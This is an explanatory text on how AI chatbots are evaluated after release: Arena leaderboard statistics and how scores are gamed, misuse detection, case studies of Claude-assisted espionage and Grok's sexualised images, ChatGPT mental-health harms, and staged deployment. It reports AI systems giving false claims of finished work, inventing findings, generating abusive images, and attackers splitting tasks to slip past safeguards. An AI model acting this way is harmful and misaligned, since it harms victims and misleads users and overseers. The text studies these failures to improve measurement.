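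Measuring wellbeing itself takes the most time and effort, because a company has to survey the same people more than once and wait in between. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,600 people to complete it in each group. A large company can easily arrange that, so the wait is the greater burden. The trials by Allcott et al. and Fang et al. each took four weeks and still didn't show what happens over a year. A chatbot trial as long as Pandora's would finish in July 2028 if it started in October 2026.

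## How crowdsourced leaderboards rank models and how they are gamed

A *pairwise leaderboard* is a public ranking of models computed from people's votes between two anonymous answers. It gives developers human feedback much sooner than trials of wellbeing, which take weeks or longer, or even simple A/B tests, which need a product with enough users. It has its own voters, includes competitors' models and can test a model before release. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

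A vote shows which answer someone prefers just after reading it, so a leaderboard can reward flattery as easily as an A/B test can. High scores attract customers and investors, which gives developers a reason to raise their scores in ways that don't make a model more useful.

### From a vote to a rank

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The site reveals the models' names after the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. It counts only votes cast before the names appear, and it draws a new pair of models after each vote.

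The share of votes a model wins is a poor score because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so the result depends partly on the order of the games. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, describes in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) how it replaced Elo with the *Bradley-Terry model*. This model treats each competitor's strength as fixed and fits all the votes at once, which made the ratings more stable and the confidence intervals more precise.

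In the Bradley-Terry model, competitor i has a strength πᵢ and beats competitor j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Arena converts strengths into scores on a scale like that of chess. If one model's score is D points higher than another's, the probability that it wins a vote between them, leaving out ties, is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena*, a set of slides by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, points out that this is in practice a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The regression can also compare competitors that have never met. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pairing. Multiplying them gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, so A should win 69% of the time.

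Small gaps in score mean little. With a gap of 10 points, the better model wins 51.4% of votes. The table shows how many votes between the two models, excluding ties, are needed to detect a gap at the usual 5% significance and 80% power.

| Gap in score | Win rate of the higher model | Decisive direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 380 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,400 |
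| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 38,000 |

### How long a reliable score takes

A voter decides within minutes, so nearly all the delay comes from collecting enough votes. Arena (2026) reports 9,241,799 votes and 427 models for its main text leaderboard on 22 November 2026. That is an average of about 7,000 votes a day since the first ranking in spring 2023. If 100 models were in rotation and all appeared equally often, they would form 4,950 pairs. Each pair would get one or two votes a day, so collecting 9,500 direct votes between two particular models would take about 18 years.

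The Bradley-Terry model shortens the wait because it uses every comparison of either model against any opponent. After n decisive votes against opponents of similar strength, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points (347 is 2 × 400/ln 10). The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. Arena's published intervals fit this rule well. One of its leaderboards lists ±25 points for a model with 605 votes, ±12 for one with 2,927 and ±6 for one with 14,330.

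By the same rule, detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 19,000 votes on each model, or four and a half months at the example's rate of 140 comparisons per model per day. A gap of 50 points takes about 760 votes on each model, or less than a week. A developer can therefore learn quickly from Arena that a new model is much better than an old one, but not that this week's version is slightly better than last week's. Showing new models more often produces their scores sooner but leaves fewer votes for the other models.

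The gaps between the top models are mostly small. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, seven more than the next model. The model in 10th place had 1,501, so the leader would beat it in only 54% of decisive votes. Since late 2025, Arena has shown a *rank spread* next to each rank, which gives the best and worst positions compatible with all the models' confidence intervals. On the leaderboard with the intervals above, the model in 8th place could have been anywhere from 3rd to 30th.

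More voters would narrow the intervals, and Arena has many. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform had more than 10 million monthly visitors, 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by June 2026. But narrow intervals don't make the voters representative. Arena (2026) classifies 3.1 million of the text leaderboard's votes, a third, as software and IT services. A developer whose customers are mostly teachers or nurses learns less from these votes than the narrow intervals suggest.

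### The pull of length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and bullet points. Sometimes the longer answer really is better, but a developer can also gain votes by making the same content longer and tidier. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment called *style control*, which adds four features of the answers to the regression: length, and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression then becomes

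ln(P/(1 − P)) = (ln 10/400)D + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each β measures how strongly that feature attracts votes. For length, the difference is divided by the total, so if one answer has 600 tokens and the other 400, x₁ is 0.2 before rescaling. D is now the score gap that remains after the regression attributes part of the votes to style.

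Length had the strongest effect of the four. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models with a polished style, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment is still rough. If models that give more complete explanations also write longer answers, the regression can count the benefit of completeness as an effect of style and remove credit that a model deserved. Style control also corrects only for features that somebody has chosen to count, so it doesn't remove the effect of charm, confidence and flattery, which can win votes in an answer of any length.

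### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models and advertised a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The version that ranked second on the leaderboard was an experimental variant that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and it was different from the one people could download.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it entered in 32nd place, according to TechCrunch. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

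The score was for the experimental variant, which the public could not use. The votes were presumably real, so a larger sample or better protection against fraud would not have solved this problem. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before a model's official release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version.

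Meta had a second advantage, which that rule doesn't cover. Before the release, it privately tested many variants and could choose which to publish.

### Picking the luckiest of many variants

A developer often has several candidate models that do well on different offline evaluations, and votes from strangers in private testing can help it choose. The problem is that the same votes then become the chosen model's published score.

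Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that voters would like equally well in the long run, and each receives about 1,500 votes. The standard error of each score is then 9 points, so chance will raise some scores and lower others. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant's score will be about 18 points too high. In November 2026, an extra 18 points would have lifted the fifth-placed model on the text leaderboard to second. A competitor that tests only one variant gains nothing from chance on average.

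If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and the more they differ, the smaller the share due to luck. For example, if their true scores also have a standard deviation of 9 points, the best measured score will be about 25 points above the average variant's true score, and about half of that lead will be real.

New votes reduce the error. If Arena combines the 1,500 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, the 18 points of luck shrink to about 8, and after 13,500 new votes they shrink to about 2. But by then the developer may have announced the model's rank and moved on to the next model. At 140 votes a day, 13,500 votes would take more than three months, though Arena may show a new model much more often.

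### The dispute over private tests and data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how Arena had treated different developers. They combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their own experience of submitting models led to the study. LMArena, as Arena was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

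Singh and colleagues looked for private tests by collecting about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, including models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private variants from universities. They call this private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies.

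Arena replied that it had published rules for private tests in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for. The first point is supported by the LMSYS (2024) policy, which allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately, and withdraw a model. But Arena also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one hadn't. A developer could have read the rules without realising that a rival was testing 27 models at once.

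It is harder to settle whether Arena gave some companies better treatment. Arena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere had no private variants on the main leaderboard until they submitted four for their own experiments. The totals may differ because Arena's also includes models for images. Large companies would submit more variants even under equal rules, since they develop more.

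The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues describe the result of their simulation both as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and as a gain of about 50 points from 20. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the result. Arena calculated that a developer that runs 50 tests with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points. A simple calculation that assumes equally good variants gives 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible. A gain of 100 points would require variants that differ a lot in quality.

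The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best result exploits this noise. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

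Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena's first public replies didn't address this selection. Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, which doesn't help if the company chose that model for its score. He asked for a note beside each leading model with the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. This seems to me the strongest part of the criticism, because it holds whether the average gain is 11 points or 50.

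Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models took part in 20.4% of all comparisons and Google's in 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. Together, the two open categories had 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that Arena gave as the true share of open models when it objected that the researchers had left out models such as Llama.

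Arena sampled models unequally. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while one from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Arena says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it, and Arena weights the votes to correct for unequal sampling. More appearances do give developers an advantage by letting them collect more prompts. A company that runs its own model on Arena sees every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may get only a fifth of the data. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

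Those prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To see what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of a Llama model of similar size.

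| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, which would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale. Arena replied that no humans had voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show a gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair because, although ArenaHard has closely matched Arena's ranking of existing models, its judge is a language model, which may score the habits learned from Arena data higher than people would. The researchers concluded that the gain was specific to Arena, since scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model converses, so the trained model may also have become better at ordinary chat.

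Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because the prompts change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that is good at Russian but left the rotation early keeps a score based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. The difference between types of developer was modest, with Arena having retired 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones.

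### Votes cast in bad faith

Dishonest votes can also raise a model's score. Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent this, but a model can be recognised from patterns in its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. Using an offline copy of Arena, they estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds could be enough, in simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes. Even votes on pairs that didn't include the promoted model helped, because the regression links all the models' scores.

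The numbers are this low because the gaps between models are small. A model that has won half of 10,000 votes gains about 10 points from 300 dishonest ones. Both studies used simulations, so they show that the leaderboard was vulnerable, not that anyone had rigged it.

Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. The developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Arena still lets visitors vote as many times as they like, so it has to detect suspicious voting instead of enforcing one vote per person.

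### Arena as a business

Arena became a company in spring 2025 and, according to the research firm Sacra, raised $100 million in its first round in May. In September it began selling evaluations to businesses and AI labs, including those whose models it ranks. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June.

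Arena's customers pay according to how much they use the service (The Next Web, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). Sacra thinks much of the early revenue came from a few laboratories and large businesses. Arena therefore depends on companies with a strong interest in their own rank, and earns more when they test more. If paid evaluations include tests of unreleased variants, a strict limit on such tests would reduce its revenue. None of this is evidence that Arena has favoured a customer. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check the published scores, but not the results that developers chose to keep private.

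Arena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for.

| Request in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Developers receive private results; Arena lists only models available to the public |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, as far as capacity permits |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
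| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty fastest | Roughly equal sampling, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

The most important change is that when a developer releases a model after private testing, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived to reduce the effect of luck. In 2025, Arena had proposed doing this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and requiring 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Readers can see from the label that a score may fall, but not how many variants the developer tried.

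Arena also removed two smaller points from *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The 30 April version said that developers could choose a system prompt for a public model and that Arena showed new and leading models more often. The removal doesn't prove that these practices have ended.

### Rankings for agents

A vote between two answers is a poor way to judge an agent that spends an hour changing files, because the voter may not be able to tell whether the work is correct. In June 2026, Arena introduced Agent Mode, in which visitors give models longer tasks. By the end of the month, it was handling more than 5 million conversation turns a month, according to Angelopoulos. The agent leaderboards use signals from the work itself, such as whether the task succeeded and how well the model used its tools. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes an Alignment Index, added in October,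 which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work.

It is harder to score well on these measures through charm or formatting, but the scores depend on definitions that Arena has to choose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that many models moved on the leaderboard when Arena changed how it measures reliability on the command line. The new score counts failures per command, so a session without failures now counts in a model's favour.

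Arena is also trying to avoid waiting for votes. In July 2026 it launched AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of past votes. As with Meta's predicted hearts, these scores may become less reliable once developers train models to raise them.

### Whether developers still steer by the scores

Developers still use Arena. It had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by April 2025, and its later revenue suggests that laboratories find the results worth paying for. They may be paying mainly for detailed results, such as which kinds of prompt a model handles badly, and these can help even a company that ignores its overall rank. Public evidence doesn't show how much weight any laboratory gives the score when deciding what to release.

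The text leaderboard has become less useful for that decision as the leading models' scores have moved closer together. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was one point below Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, far too small a gap to guide a choice between them. No OpenAI model was in the top ten. OpenAI's models may be worse at everyday chat, voters may dislike their style, or the company may no longer tune them for this kind of vote, but readers can't tell which from the ranking.

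Willison describes a 2025 proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to look instead at usage rankings from OpenRouter, a service that lets businesses switch easily between models. Its customers pay for what they use and often run their own tests, so they have good reason to choose carefully. But one very large customer can distort the rankings, and a cheap model may rank highly because of its price. Usage also responds to a new model more slowly than votes do, because customers first have to try the model in their own products and decide to keep it.

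## Misuse and harm found only after release

Ratings, A/B tests and leaderboards measure how users react to a model's ordinary answers. They reveal little about a dangerous answer that one user in millions receives, and harmful answers can even score well, since users who wanted them are usually pleased to get them. Developers learn about such cases mostly by searching users' conversations with a released model, or from outsiders who notice the damage.

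### Why tests before release miss harm

Pre-release tests are too small to find rare harms. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n test conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no case in n conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

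If a harm occurred once in 10 million conversations, a product with 100 million conversations a day would see about ten cases a day. The table shows what a test that finds no cases would rule out.

| Test conversations with no case | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 30 |
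| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

A test of 100,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of containing a case. However, the test could also find none if there were 3,000 cases a day.

The rule assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that someone recognises every case of a fault. Developers can find faults with fewer conversations if they choose difficult ones, as OpenAI did for its mental health tests, but they then have to estimate separately how often users will encounter them. OpenAI has tried to do this by forecasting failure rates from old conversations.

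Test prompts can also differ unintentionally from real use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai with the public WildChat and LMSYS collections. WildChat contained many requests for prompts to use with image generators, and LMSYS contained more attempts to test a model's limits. A developer who tested a model on either collection would be preparing for somewhat different users. After a lawsuit in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could degrade in long conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a problem that a test made up of single questions would not detect.

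Finally, people find uses that the testers didn't think of. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. Someone testing one conversation at a time could not have found this.

### Searching live traffic

The most direct way to find abuse is to run a *classifier*, a model that sorts conversations into categories such as harmful and harmless. It can check each conversation as it happens and block an answer or flag the account. When a category is rare, however, even a good classifier will flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a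 classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people in distress.

Someone also has to define a classifier's categories in advance. Anthropic built Clio partly to find problems that nobody had defined. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then turns each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. Another model gives each group a title and description, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, this process recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.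 Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

For ordinary research, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts and removes descriptions with private information. For safety work, Anthropic omits these two steps so that a few authorised employees can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts. They review the conversations before banning anyone. Anthropic found the spam accounts this way, along with a network that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play and people who resold access to Claude. It also used Clio after the October 2024 release that first let Claude operate a computer, because it knew its testers could not have anticipated every risk. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes the system's privacy claims.

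Clio can also help developers find mistakes in their classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two broadly agreed across groups of conversations (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers both make.

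Clustering works only when many conversations resemble one another. Tamkin and colleagues say it can't find a single example of extreme misuse, and a classifier may also miss it if the misuse is of a new kind. Developers therefore also rely on investigators, who follow leads across accounts and over time. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations. Outsiders sometimes have better evidence than the developer, who sees only the attacker's conversations with the chatbot. A company under attack, for example, can see what is happening on its own network.

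### Three cases by date

The table covers two espionage campaigns that used Claude and a wave of sexualised images that users made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

| Case | First misuse | Detection | Response | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | No date given | Mid-September 2025 | Account bans over the following ten days | 13 November 2025 |
| Grok images | By 25 December 2025, with a surge from 31 December | Publicly visible from the start | Limited to paying users on 8 January 2026, wider restrictions announced on 14 January | An outside analysis published on 5 January 2026 |
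| GTG-20006 | No date given | No date given | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The operators pretended to work for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. A pre-release test could have included any one of these tasks and scored Claude's help as a good answer. Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity.

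Anthropic published the case about two months after detecting it. It also improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect such misuse earlier. Anthropic doesn't say when the misuse began, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took, which is the delay that matters most to the victims. Some stages of the attack took Claude one to four hours and the human operators a few minutes, so even a one-day delay could have led to significant harm. Claude sometimes invented findings, which slowed the attackers because they had to check its results.

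The Grok case needed no investigation to discover, because users could ask Grok's account on the social network X to alter a photo and it would post the result publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that in a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, about half showed people in minimal clothing. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. By their conservative estimate, at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

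The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It extrapolated from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could make the estimate about 4,500 too high or too low.

Grok was generating almost half a million images a day, and each day's delay added about 200,000 sexualised images of women. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). On 8 January, X restricted image generation to paying users, which reduced the number of images but didn't prohibit the abuse. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). AI Forensics found that the share of images with minimal clothing had fallen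 below 10% by 13–14 January. However, the new limits applied only to X, and people could still make sexual images in private with Grok's app and website.

On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Anyone using engagement to make decisions would have considered that week a success.

xAI did not need millions of users to learn that Grok would carry out such requests, because one tester could have typed one. The release revealed how many people would make them after seeing others do it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company had neglected the risk. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. X had also sent the European Union three annual reports on the risks of its service, and none assessed Grok.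 When she wrote in December 2026, the European Commission had yet to conclude its investigation.

The third case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates to 10 September. The group GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic considers its methods consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used AI at every stage. When security software detected one of its malicious programs, AI agents altered the program until the software no longer detected it. Recognising an attacker's tools normally gives defenders time, and this automation takes much of that time away.

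Microsoft had described one of the group's techniques in July, two months before Anthropic's report, so other defenders could learn about part of the campaign without waiting for Anthropic. Anthropic says it also shared intelligence privately with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Everyone else waits much longer for its public reports. An operation it stopped in December 2025 would have become public about nine months later. Meanwhile, attackers were learning from one another or reaching the same ideas independently. Anthropic found that the way of working it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

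### Harm without an attacker

Many of the people ChatGPT harmed in 2025 were not trying to misuse it. That March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and material involving child exploitation, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI couldn't see how widespread the problem was.

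Reporters later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These numbers are a minimum, because they include only the cases the reporters could find.

OpenAI published its own estimates in October 2025. The table shows them as numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
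|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversations helpful. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the results. Mental health professionals told the reporters that the company may be underestimating the risk.

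Possible signs of psychosis or mania were rare, but far more common than the one-in-10-million harm in the earlier example. If the rate was similar in early 2025, a random sample of 4,300 users would have had a 95% chance of including at least one person with these signs. OpenAI had more than enough conversations to notice the problem but wasn't looking for it.

OpenAI also had reason to look for these harms. In 2020, its researchers saw users become dependent on Replika, a companion app that ran on its technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes received disturbingly detailed guidance. She told reporters that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

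About seven months passed between the emails and the estimates. OpenAI now searches for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its October tests for emotional reliance and mental health also let it check a new model for problems that users revealed in an earlier one. The company can use live traffic to check whether a fix works in practice. OpenAI estimates that its October update reduced the share of unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Judging those answers is uncertain, since the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

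### How quickly developers can respond

Once someone identifies an abusive account, banning it takes effect almost immediately and doesn't affect other users. But a group can use many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train competing models. At their peak, they exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, so banning one account would have removed about 0.03% of the traffic on average. Attackers can also use other people's accounts. In another case from the September report, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

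A filter can stop the same request from any account, but it takes time to build and test, and it may block harmless requests. It also protects only the products where the company installs it, as the restrictions on Grok showed. Developers can change a system prompt within hours, but this has a weaker effect than retraining. They can also restore an earlier model, which took about a day for GPT-4o in April 2025. A rollback brings back the old model's faults, however, and it does not help if every earlier version has the same problem.

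None of these responses works fully for a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, remove the filters and write a new system prompt. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old copies or make people switch. It also can't search conversations on other people's computers, so it may never learn about the misuse.

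Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do so without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets a deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These periods begin when the developer discovers the incident or learns of its model's involvement, so they don't limit how long the developer can take to notice the incident.

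### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release gives the developer time to notice harm while relatively few people are using the model. Suppose a product has 100 million conversations a day and a harm occurs in one of every 10 million. The developer notices the harm after three cases and then takes a day to withdraw the model. After a full release, the first three cases occur in about seven hours, and about ten more occur during the withdrawal. If only 1% of conversations use the new model, the first three cases take 30 days on average, and another during the withdrawal is unlikely. The staged release therefore prevents about ten cases but delays the discovery by about a month.

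More common problems appear much sooner. One percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 8 million people, and about 5,600 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. A short first stage would be enough to compare how two models respond to these users, if the company measured those responses.

Developers can also choose who gets access first. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations for defensive security work. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. It reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI could therefore learn from public use of the model without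 giving everyone those abilities.

But a small vetted group is a poor sample of future users. If 50 organisations hold 1,000 conversations a day each, a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations will take an average of 200 days to appear. Vetting is also meant to exclude the people most likely to misuse the model, so the developer learns little about what they would try. In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging, but restricted access may also have kept attackers away, and some misuse may have escaped detection.

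Such a group also includes few of the people who become attached to a chatbot or talk to it during a crisis. Employees who use a model to repair software are unlikely to confide in it for hours every night, so they might not discover this kind of harm even if the first stage lasted a year.

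## Internal deployment to staff and AI agents

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that made it, by staff or by other AI agents, often before release. Employees are usually the first people to use a new model. For a coding tool, internal deployment is probably the fastest source of feedback from real use, because the company's programmers do much the same work as its customers.

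### Why a company's own use gives faster feedback

Suppose a coding agent freezes whenever a project contains a very large file. A customer may press thumbs down or go back to another tool, but an employee can tell the colleague who wrote that part of the agent which file caused the problem and attach the full session log. The colleague may have a fix by the evening, and the employee can try it the next morning. The company can get this kind of report without launching the agent.

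Internal use works well for faults that one person can recognise and describe. If 1,000 engineers each hold ten sessions a day, a fault that affects one session in 1,000 appears about ten times a day, and one good report may be enough to fix it. Much rarer faults are unlikely to appear in so few sessions. A company's staff is also too small to measure slight improvements. With 500 engineers on each of two versions, an A/B test can reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more in an outcome that occurs half the time.

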